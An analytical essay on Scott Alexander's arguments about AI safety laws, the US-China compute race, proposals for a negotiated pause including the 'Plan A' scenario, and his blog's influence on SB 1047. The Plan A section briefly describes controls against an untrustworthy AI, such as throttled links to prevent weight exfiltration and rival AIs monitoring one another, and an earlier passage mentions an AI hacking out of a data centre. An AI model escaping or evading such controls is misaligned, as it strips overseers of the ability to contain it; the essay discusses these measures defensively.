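Alexander thought that people who cared about the race should worry most about chip exports. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, America would add only about twice as much. Once America's advantage in total chips had also fallen from tenfold to twofold, its lead would shrink by 8 to 17 months by the formula above, about 80 times as much as it would from Alexander's 2%.

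He pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported these sales. His main example was David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who had worked to loosen export controls. It is fair to call people who hold both positions inconsistent, but that doesn't show that safety rules would have little effect on America's lead.

### Ways the rules might help

Alexander first argued that safety rules might extend America's lead by improving security, since precautions that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also stop Chinese spies from hacking their way in. He called SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in existence, quoting wording that differs slightly from the final text in GovBuddy. The final text only requires a company to describe its precautions publicly and follow that description, so a careless company could comply by describing weak ones.

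He also noted that governments could use chip tracking to catch smugglers. If it worked, its benefits could far outweigh its drawbacks, because smuggling cut America's advantage in new compute from 31-fold to 10-fold. But none of the laws he was defending required chip tracking, so this benefit would depend on a future rule.

He also hoped that American caution would strengthen people in China who wanted more caution there. One Astral Codex Ten reader warned that the Chinese government might promote sincere scientists for its own purposes, and suggested refusing to make any concession that China only promised to match later. SB 53 is consistent with that suggestion, since California did not adopt it in exchange for a promise.

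Finally, Alexander argued that a small AI disaster could provoke a huge overreaction, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did in aviation. If safety rules halved the chance of such a disaster and added 1% to the cost of training, he thought they would probably be worthwhile. If the overreaction would set American AI back by 180 days, halving the chance of disaster would save an average of 90 days multiplied by the original chance. The rules themselves would cause a delay of 1.6 to 3.2 days, so they would save more time than they lost if the original chance was above roughly 2% to 4%. That threshold is low, but Alexander gave no evidence that publishing safety plans would nearly halve the risk.

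### Krishnan's rebuttal

The essayist Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work, because every extra person who has to be consulted slows down everyone else. He estimated that Facebook's legal department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, and thought it slowed the company by much more than that. He also doubted that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI labs want to hire would put up with more compliance work.

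Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that Krishnan was counting friction twice, since the lab employees had already raised the estimate from 0.1% to 1% to allow for it. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as the extra cost. But he said that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself meant a limit on how fast an organisation can move.

A company that pays 2% more for every training run stays three to six days behind where it would have been, while one that works 2% more slowly falls another seven days behind each year. If it works 10% more slowly, it loses a full year in a decade. Alexander himself expected China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and to have the advantage after that, so losing a year could matter a great deal.

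Alexander's view of Colorado's law also supports Krishnan's argument. Alexander judged that law by the fear and bureaucracy it would create, which nobody could measure, but judged the safety laws by their estimated cost. He could reply that OpenAI has lawyers and a small clinic doesn't, but Krishnan's example was Facebook, which has plenty of lawyers.

The best answer to Krishnan came from a commenter on Strange Loop Canon, who pointed out that the leading labs already did almost everything on Alexander's list, including testing with governments before release. A law can't slow a company down much by requiring what it already does. Krishnan himself had said that the labs spent enormous sums on testing and monitoring. And Facebook's lawyers handle all of the company's legal business, so the strain they cause is weak evidence of what one disclosure law would do. But a law that changes so little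 can't make the leading labs much safer either. It can still stop them from abandoning these practices when competition gets tougher and make less careful companies adopt them.

Krishnan also distrusted the claim that China was content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, believed in superintelligence, and the Chinese government had often moved money very quickly once it saw an opportunity. Alexander replied that China wasn't behaving like a country that expected superintelligence within five years. Its government gave AI computing too little support and was rumoured to be making companies use Chinese chips even when better Western ones were available. Krishnan thought this showed only that China would accept losses now for gains later. Whatever China believed, a shortage of chips limited what it could do in the next few years.

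Krishnan's broadest objection was that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and that their value depends on how the future turns out. He listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how hard alignment is, and gave each one four possible settings, which makes 4^5 = 1,024 possible worlds. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to choose the probabilities and simulate the worlds. The result went slightly against regulation, by 1.5% in Alexander's reading. Krishnan didn't claim that the result was accurate, and it shows only that the answer depends on many assumptions.

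Alexander asked whether rules slowing America by 2% would be as bad as a lack of rules killing everyone. He conceded that the rules were probably useless or slightly harmful in most scenarios, but thought they prevented extinction in a few. Krishnan doubted that the current proposals would do much in those few, and Alexander's post doesn't show that they would. But the two disagreed little about practical policy. Krishnan thought that transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release could all help, and SB 53 contains some version of each.

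### The rules that arrived in 2026

Alexander was right that audits would come next. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It therefore resembles Ball's proposal with audits added. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

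He did not foresee how much the White House would do without Congress. That same month, Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the structure but regretted that it was voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. About a week later, the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Hendrix (2026) examines that step in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

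By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and said that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry had begun to miss the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

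This doesn't directly refute Alexander, because he was predicting what safety campaigners would ask for, and the framework came from an administration that had at first opposed most AI regulation. But a company planning its next model has to deal with all the rules, whoever wanted them. It can't budget for a framework it hasn't seen, or for a power to block its model, which has no fixed cost. Alexander's 1–2% is a fair estimate for laws like SB 53, but it doesn't reliably indicate what American AI companies faced a year later.

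A full 30-day wait before every release would be five to ten times as long as the delay implied by Alexander's 2%. The added delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the company was doing its own testing. In 2026 there was a dispute over whether Chinese companies were distilling American models. To the extent that they were, they could make progress without matching America's compute, so a tenfold compute lead put America ahead by less time than Alexander assumed. Stronger protection for model weights wouldn't stop them, because distillation needs only a model's answers. Delaying a release might stop them for a while, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use.

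The applications layer could suffer more. American businesses would get each new model up to a month later, and foreign customers who lost access to an American model, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June, would have a good reason to try a Chinese one.

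## The 2026 case for a pause agreed with China

In 2025 Alexander argued that safety laws would hardly affect America's race with China. By March 2026 he was arguing that the two countries should negotiate a way out of the race. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a Supporter proposes talks with China about a mutual pause. An Opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone, until someone cuts his microphone.

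Alexander was mocking a habit of argument, but the Supporter sets out a fairly complete proposal despite the interruptions. America would start talking to China now. If China refused, the two sides could still work on a preliminary framework and keep it ready for a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to change both governments' minds. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, using methods the Supporter expects to be less intrusive than nuclear inspections. They would agree beforehand on a red line that would start the pause, and on green lines, the means of controlling AI they would require before development resumed. Companies would slow the training of new AIs but keep running existing ones, so people could go on using their current chatbots.

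The Supporter thinks China might be interested in a pause because it is behind and has more to gain from a halt. Xi Jinping has voiced some concern about AI, and low-level discussions with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. But the Supporter concedes that China might refuse, or sign and then cheat. He also grants that a pause could delay real benefits, and that a gradual plan could turn into general opposition to technology. He promises unspecified steps to prevent that, and he says the "math mostly works out" on monitoring but doesn't show the math.

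### Who wants to pause alone?

Many readers thought the Opponent was a straw man. One said the post was useless in a real debate, because it would be insulting to send someone an article that portrays their side as a fool. Others pointed out that the Supporter keeps offering the Opponent good objections. In replies that are evidently his, Alexander estimated that about 80% of the articles he had read against pausing followed this pattern. He wanted to make the pattern so obvious that people would stop using it.

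Alexander had evidence that campaigners wanted an international pause. PauseAI says a treaty must include China, and Yudkowsky says that no country should have to fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then America and China, then everyone else. But one reader found that neither of the best-known public appeals, the 2023 open letter and the later statement on superintelligence, explicitly asked for an international agreement. The letter said that a pause should cover every key developer, but people could easily read it as a demand that American labs stop, so the campaigners caused some of the confusion themselves.

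Another reader suspected that many campaigners would want to pause even if China refused. Alexander had written that "almost nobody" wanted a unilateral pause, and had promised to criticise anyone who did. Seven months later he did so in *Against SURA*, where by Mowshowitz's summary he described a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists in favour of stopping unilaterally. Much of that dispute was about companies and their employees, while the March dialogue was about countries. But his definition of the position he attacked includes countries that restrict AI whether or not China does, so the reader's suspicion was better founded than the dialogue suggests.

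### Chips, cheating and secret programmes

The readers who argued about the substance worried most about what China would do during a pause. If the pause covers only training, China can spend it building chip factories and then leave the agreement with much of the gap closed. One reader imagined America discovering the cheating at once and still finding that its ten-year lead had shrunk to two years. Someone replied that China's weakness today makes this the best time to negotiate. That weakness may be why China would sign, but it could also make an American president unwilling to. A better answer, which the dialogue doesn't mention, is to include chip production in the agreement, as Karnofsky suggested in 2023.

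Readers also distrusted their own government. One expected an American military or intelligence agency to secretly break the pause, whatever the public wanted. Another thought there was almost no chance that the US military would accept Chinese inspectors, and imagined both governments negotiating weak inspections because both meant to cheat.

One reader thought even this would be a win, because secret projects earn nothing from customers and can't improve their models by releasing them to millions of people, so AI would advance more slowly. The reply was that safety research would suffer more than capabilities. Alignment researchers would be left studying the last public models while governments built new ones for war, using methods no outsider could examine. This is Belrose's argument about feedback, and it is stronger here than it was in 2023 because the hidden models would be the dangerous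 ones. The Supporter admits that cheating is possible but doesn't address research moving into secret projects.

Some of the suggested loopholes were less serious. A reader proposed that China could update WeChat, its dominant messaging app, to train AI on 2% of every phone's battery. Others answered that phones have the wrong chips and connect to each other far too slowly. Another reader pointed out that the US Air Force once built a computing cluster from about 2,000 PlayStation 3 consoles. That shows ordinary hardware can handle some training, but a pause on frontier models has to catch only the largest runs, which need thousands of powerful chips exchanging data very quickly.

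### What Plan A asks of the two countries

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published a detailed version of the proposal, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. It describes a world in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The named authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Larsen had argued for a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate.

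Alexander presented the plan to his readers in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he openly advocates for it. The plan contains some of his writing, though less than *AI 2027* does. He and the team decided not to list him as an author, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely. He had also recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology it depends on.

Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which America makes only good decisions and every other country behaves as it plausibly would. After several frightening models, the president offers to regulate AI jointly with China. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and prefers an enforced tie to losing. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the result, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

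The authors assume that each side will cheat if it can, so they start with the chips:

- The two governments tell the few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that make them, to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check.
- They trace existing chips through the records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Most are in data centres too big and power-hungry to hide. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
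- They move almost all of these chips to licensed data centres, where the other side can install monitoring equipment and send auditors.

The equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. That is a good reason to start work on it before there is an agreement. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) surveys several ways to verify a slowdown and, like Alexander's Supporter, imagines governments adopting them after a warning shot.

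Once the chips are under control, development continues for several years.

| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | America and China agree, and bring the chips under joint control |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at about the level of the top human geniuses |
| Around 2040 | If researchers are very sure the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over such things as nuclear weapons |

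Unlike the March proposal, in which companies would hold back on training new AIs, Plan A would have them first train much better ones, which people worldwide could use. The long stop would come at a level where the authors think humans could still control an untrustworthy AI. Network connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from rival companies would monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. Meanwhile, billions of copies of the AIs would work on alignment.

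Alexander allows about ten years for this stage, but his dates leave only about five. He says he puts the intelligence explosion soon after 2040 for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs ask for more time, even until 2100, to be sure, they should get it.

A ceiling at the level of top human geniuses may also be hard to apply. Vitalik Buterin observed in November that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A model can outperform every mathematician and still make poor decisions about a business or a laboratory. The two governments would have to agree which abilities count, and each would want to exempt the ones where it was ahead.

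### The missing 1.5 per cent

Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch the plan over fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on university equipment, and the other disasters he fears would have more time to happen.

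The hidden chips set a deadline as well. The authors calculate that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI capable of an intelligence explosion. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a country hides a fraction *f* of its chips, gets no new ones, and finds better algorithms that halve the compute needed for a given result every *h* years. The hidden chips can then do whatever all its chips could have done at the start after

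*h* × log₂(1/*f*) years.

| Share of chips hidden | Halving every 9 months | Halving every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |
| 5% | 3.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

In 2023 Barnett cited a halving time of nine months for computer vision. On this measure the wait exceeds ten years only if the halving time is at least 20 months. That could well be right for a secret team, which would have few chips to spare for experiments and couldn't recruit openly. The true wait could also be longer because catching up with the whole country's earlier compute might not be enough to start an intelligence explosion. But the team could borrow methods from the legal laboratories, and might even distil the permitted models, since the authors want everyone to have access to them. The estimate isn't unreasonable, though I would expect a sceptical general to attack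 it early on.

The table also shows how much the cheater's timeline depends on the inspectors. If they missed 10% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the cheater would reach the same point in a little over half the time.

### Objections to the plan

The obvious difficulty is getting China to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. Plan A partly avoids keeping China in second place, because both countries raise the ceiling together. But a shared ceiling doesn't give them equal numbers of chips, and the country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Alexander points out that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by a factor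 of (2.5/2)^10, or about nine, in ten years. Plan A would address this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, which would require a second agreement at least as intrusive as the first.

Alexander argues that Americans should accept a tie even though they are ahead, because an uncontrolled race probably ends in extinction or in rule by a few people, and the slow path would still be astonishingly fast. In the scenario, every American gets a yearly dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander writes that if Cowen wants double-digit growth, Plan A offers triple-digit growth. This argument will persuade only people who already expect AI to be that powerful, as Alexander admits. He writes that if AI only produces a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and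 the choice hardly matters.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of the plan was too strange to persuade politicians. The authors shared this worry and moved their ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text. Someone on LessWrong suggested dismantling the supply chain for AI chips instead, since inspectors can spot a new chip factory more easily than a new algorithm. That would be simpler to enforce, but it would give up most of the wealth Alexander hopes to use to win over the plan's opponents.

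### Pacing the frontier

A few weeks after Plan A came out, employees of AI companies took up part of the idea. On 28 July they published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about it, it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

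Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, which is to give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, according to the Chinese commentator 瓦砾村夫 (*Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*, 2026).

When cynics doubted that such warnings were sincere, Alexander answered in October by going through Amodei's past. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make the companies cooperate. He then hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of labs working with an international body. This history is convincing evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it doesn't show whether his proposals go far enough.

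His second essay, on 30 November, made that question more pressing. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the main announcement, that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate us from the critical point, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

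Amodei also wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed on behalf of Plan A's team. Lifland thought safety would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. His team now wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and to resume only if negotiations failed. Although this plan allows research to resume, the pause would begin before China had agreed to anything, so it is closer to what the Opponent in Alexander's dialogue feared than anything the Supporter proposes.

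### If the talks fail

Alexander had by then set out his own fallback in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October, which sorts the options into two groups. He uses "Plan A" for any global pause, hopefully lasting decades, so it is broader than the AI Futures Project's scenario. Plan C, for a world where governments don't agree, is the surgical pause he reviewed in 2023, with the companies in charge of it. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then stop together just before superintelligence and use their joint lead for alignment research. He thinks stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, the "SURA" of the title, would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the chances of a global pause.

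By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under Plan C, even if every American company joined, they would have about a year at most to do what Lifland thinks needs many years. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander said the underlying disagreement was partly about whether 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century could solve alignment. If they could, a year near the end could be worth more than decades now. He also assumed that AI would improve over months before it improved over days, since otherwise nobody would have time to stop at the last moment.

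Buterin objected that Plan C amounts to crude nationalism about AI, the view that we are the good guys and so should build it first. He reminded Alexander that Alexander's own essays from the 2010s favoured methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Anybody can race, and a Chinese laboratory that trusts its own values could adopt Plan C word for word.

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to pause, but he denies that a side must surrender if its attempt to negotiate fails. He says he opposes war but doesn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead compares a careful company to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before a drug cartel can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A careful company's superintelligence might endanger the world, which Ukraine's victory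 wouldn't. So Alexander's analogy works only if care greatly reduces that danger, which is the point in dispute.

Irving accused Alexander of attacking a straw man, the same complaint Alexander had made in March. Irving admitted that his own alternative, a conditional pause by one company, would also be hard, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. But it would risk only part of the lead that Plan C depends on.

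In October 2023, Alexander wanted a strong pause only if other countries would cooperate, and he had little faith in global agreements. By 2026, a global pause was his first choice, and he was recommending grants for the equipment to enforce one. He has become more hopeful about a treaty, though according to Mowshowitz he still thinks it probably won't happen. He still worries that stopping technology for too long leads to poverty and stagnation, and he still wants superintelligence eventually.

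## What influence the blog had

Thousands of people read Alexander's blog, and some of the best-known people in the AI debate wrote long replies to his posts. It is much harder to show that the posts changed readers' minds or affected any law. Readers often already agree with a writer, people sometimes cite posts they have misunderstood, and a persuaded reader's call to the governor may not affect what he does.

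### How many people read about SB 1047

The best figures on the blog's audience come from Alexander's reader surveys. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 participants in the year of the fight over SB 1047, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 the following year. No figures have been found for how many people read any particular post about the bill.

Alexander seems to have published nothing on SB 1047 for four months after his May 2024 explainer, while legislators were rewriting and passing the bill. The online index *SB 1047* dates his next mention of it to 12 September, two weeks after the legislature's final votes. The index is incomplete, though. It omits the explainer, so it may have missed other posts from that summer.

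The explainer also gave readers a wrong idea of which companies the bill covered. Alexander told them it would affect most of the industry because the big AI companies are in California, and joked that anyone who wanted to build a nuclear-weapons AI could base the company in another state. At a conference that October, he learned that a company's location hardly mattered, because any state can regulate companies that do business there, and leaving a big state is almost never worth the lost business. The Supreme Court had recently allowed a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though it mostly affected farms in other states. Alexander passed this on to his readers, but by then Newsom had vetoed the bill. Ball had explained in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, that Wiener meant to cover every company "doing business" in California.

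### Who cited him

Alexander's influence is easiest to see among people who already worry about AI. Grace replied at length to his 2022 post, and the organisers of the 2023 pause debate invited him to summarise it. When he argued against unilateral stopping in October 2026, Mowshowitz, Irving, Buterin and Pace replied. That same year, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* listed him on a panel of 15 "alignment researchers", although he isn't an AI researcher. The organisers planned to compare the panel's answers with everyone else's.

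Most of these replies disagreed with him, so they are better evidence that people paid attention to him than that he persuaded them. But he did affect what people argued about. Buterin and Mowshowitz put his label, SURA, in their titles.

He also brought campaigners' views to a wider audience. According to the index entry *Pause AI*, he quoted the group PauseAI twice, describing it in November 2025 as "the most extreme organization in this category" and in March 2026 as the biggest activist group in the area.

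Outside these circles there is very little evidence that the blog had influence. There is no known citation of it by Wiener, Newsom or a legislative committee from the SB 1047 fight or the two years after it. Politicians rarely say which blogs they read, so this doesn't prove much. It is more telling that Ball doesn't mention Alexander, because Ball was looking for effective altruists who had influenced Wiener. He went through the Center for AI Safety's funding, years of donations to housing campaigns, and even a comment an OpenAI employee had made on LessWrong.

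Scott Aaronson, who supported the bill, also left the blog out. After the legislature passed SB 1047, his post *In Support of SB 1047* referred readers who wanted the details to one article in TechCrunch, two in Vox and one by Mowshowitz. After the veto, he wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that he had nothing to say about AI safety policy that Mowshowitz hadn't already said in a hundred times more detail.

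One of Aaronson's commenters, Hyman Rosen, cited Alexander as a fellow sceptic about the dangers of AI. Alexander had written that people get used to AI doing things they would once have found alarming, and call them bugs. Rosen took this to mean that Alexander wasn't impressed by AI. Aaronson replied that Alexander was talking about people's ability to get used to anything, and that AI was still improving fast. Rosen said he would continue to disagree.

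### Whether readers changed their minds

The best-documented case of someone changing their mind about SB 1047 is Alexander's own, since Mowshowitz persuaded him to support it. Alexander then urged his readers, whatever their position, to read Mowshowitz's article in *Asterisk* or the longer *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. If some of them came to support the bill as a result, Mowshowitz deserves much of the credit, and Alexander's contribution was to send him readers. In December 2024, Alexander also recommended the journalist Garrison Lovely's reporting on the bill.

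Comments under the posts are a poor guide to how many people Alexander persuaded. He noticed this when he surveyed readers about crime. His comment section seemed full of people demanding the toughest possible punishments, but in the 2025 survey 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for a tenth offence. The people who argued under his posts on SB 1047 may have been just as unrepresentative of his readers.

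A reader survey could give better evidence of influence, but none of the results Alexander highlighted from his 2025 survey is about AI regulation. They cover subjects such as Long COVID, architecture and ayahuasca. About 5,500 respondents agreed to share their answers publicly, so anyone can look for patterns in them. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read a blogger who fears it, and a survey taken once can't separate this from persuasion. To measure persuasion, Alexander would have to question the same readers before and after a post, or show the post to only some of them.

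The closest thing to a measure of his influence comes from local elections. According to *Ballots Everywhere*, reader groups in eight big American cities offered to write voting guides in 2024. *ACX Local Voting Guides* gives an example from San Francisco, where one proposition would tax ride-share companies and another would cancel that tax. The local group recommended voting for both, though only the one with more votes would take effect if both passed.

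Alexander later looked at survey respondents who had voted and had a guide for their city. About 50% said the guide had changed their vote, 30% said it hadn't convinced them, and 20% didn't know it existed. He put the total at about 500 people.

That is a real effect if people remembered correctly. It also shows that some readers will act on specific advice, though this advice came from local groups and covered questions most voters know little about. SB 1047 wasn't on the ballot, and many of the blog's readers already had strong opinions about it.

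### Calls to the governor

In his links post of 12 September, Alexander welcomed support for SB 1047 from Elon Musk, Anthropic and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar known for his work on open software and net neutrality. He also mocked the opponents' "really dumb polls", but he didn't ask anyone to act.

His one clear call to action came a few days later, as the third item in *Open Thread 347*. He wrote that Newsom was reportedly considering a veto and linked to instructions for anyone who wanted to give the governor their opinion, without saying what that opinion should be.

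Other people asked Californians more directly to support the bill. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised using legislators' official contact forms so that staff could see the sender was a constituent. It also pointed out that Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee then handling the bill, represented Berkeley and would care about messages from there. Aaronson suggested contacting the governor too.

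The bill's sponsors said that more than 4,000 supporters called Newsom's office in September and over 7,000 people signed a petition. It is unknown how many of them came from Astral Codex Ten. The item in the open thread would have had to prompt 400 people to call to account for even a tenth of the callers. That is nearly as many as the 500 people who changed their votes after reading detailed guides to their own local elections, so the item probably prompted far fewer calls.

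Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Aaronson joked that the governor either didn't read his blog or hadn't found it persuasive.

### How Wiener got interested

Alexander's October account of the veto begins with a story that gives one of his ex-girlfriends part of the credit for SB 1047. Somebody asked her to explain the danger from AI to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how he could help.

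This is plausible, but Alexander is passing on what his ex-girlfriend heard from somebody else, and he gives no date for the meeting. He also quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI, and concedes that his ex-girlfriend wasn't entirely responsible.

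Wiener gave much the same account as the *Times*. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he said that people he trusted in AI, including lab employees and startup founders, asked to talk to him about safety. He then went to a series of dinners and salons, where people worried that everyone was relying on non-binding promises from the labs. SB 1047 grew out of those conversations. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, he was discussing AI safety as early as March 2023.

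These accounts don't conflict, since Alexander's ex-girlfriend could have been one of many people who spoke to Wiener. But even if her conversation with him was decisive, Alexander doesn't say that she got her arguments from his blog.

Ball describes an older connection through Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, which had given around $5 million to campaigns for more housing, a cause Wiener had championed since at least 2018. This shows that Wiener and the effective altruists had allies in common, but not that he got his views on AI from them. Ball has better evidence in a remark by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety, who said the organisation set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener.

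### What other people did for and against the bill

The three sponsors and their allies could do things for SB 1047 that a blogger couldn't. Ball says the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor, drafted it "in all but name". According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, Musk supported it through his connection to the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports a letter of support from Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Stuart Russell. Ball says Encode Justice, another sponsor, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union.

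Anthropic's partial support came from opposing pressures inside and outside the company. According to the documentary maker, safety-minded employees wanted to back the bill, while Amazon, a major investor, disliked the rule that operators of computing clusters must identify their customers. Anthropic's letter gave legislators and the governor a reason to think that a leading lab could accept the bill. Alexander told his readers about the endorsements, but there is no sign that he obtained any.

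The documentary maker traced the opponents' talking points, which seem to have started with the investors at a16z, then appeared in Fei-Fei Li's criticism, in letters from members of Congress, and finally in Pelosi's statement. This doesn't prove copying, since several people can notice the same weakness in a bill, but evidence of this kind could show influence. Nobody seems to have traced any of Alexander's arguments this way. His comparison of the bill's certificates with a doctor's medical leave forms, for example, would be easy to recognise in a committee report or a senator's speech.

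Online argument helped change SB 1047, but the pressure came mostly from the bill's critics. Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and sent it to investors and senior people in tech, including some he expected to dislike it. He got very little response, and there was still hardly any discussion for about three months after he introduced the bill in February 2024. Then several prominent Twitter accounts that favour the fastest possible AI development attacked it. Wiener says he made large amendments after that, particularly in response to open-source developers.

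Alexander's explainer came out a few weeks before the amendments of 5 June, so readers can compare what he wanted with what legislators did.

| Alexander's view in May | The bill in June |
|---|---|
| Make clear that developers aren't responsible when a stranger greatly extends their model's training | Added a limit of 25% of the original compute |
| Clarify the rule against training a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No change |
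| Keep the test for equally capable models, with official guidance | Deleted |
| Keep the compute threshold fixed until larger models prove safe | Kept, but with a $100 million minimum cost |

Only the first change closely matches what Alexander had asked for, and Mowshowitz had suggested the 25% figure. Mowshowitz therefore has a better claim to have influenced the text, though critics had complained about the same problem. The comparison is a little unfair to Alexander, who liked most of the bill and was mainly defending it. The text would not show whether he had helped prevent a damaging amendment.

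Alexander's advice had even less influence on the law California did pass in 2025. He had mocked Newsom's group of experts and doubted Ball's suggestion, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, to split up the bill, but Wiener used both approaches. Wiener started SB 53 with the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, which he considered the least controversial parts of SB 1047. He then waited for the experts' report and added the recommendations he thought were solid.

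### Whether the blog hurt its own side

Opponents were using SB 1047's ties to effective altruism against it well before the veto. Ball noted that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might sell compliance services if the bill passed. He called the whole network an "echo chamber" whose members mostly wanted governments to put them in charge of AI. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that by July 2024 Wiener was comparing the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*.

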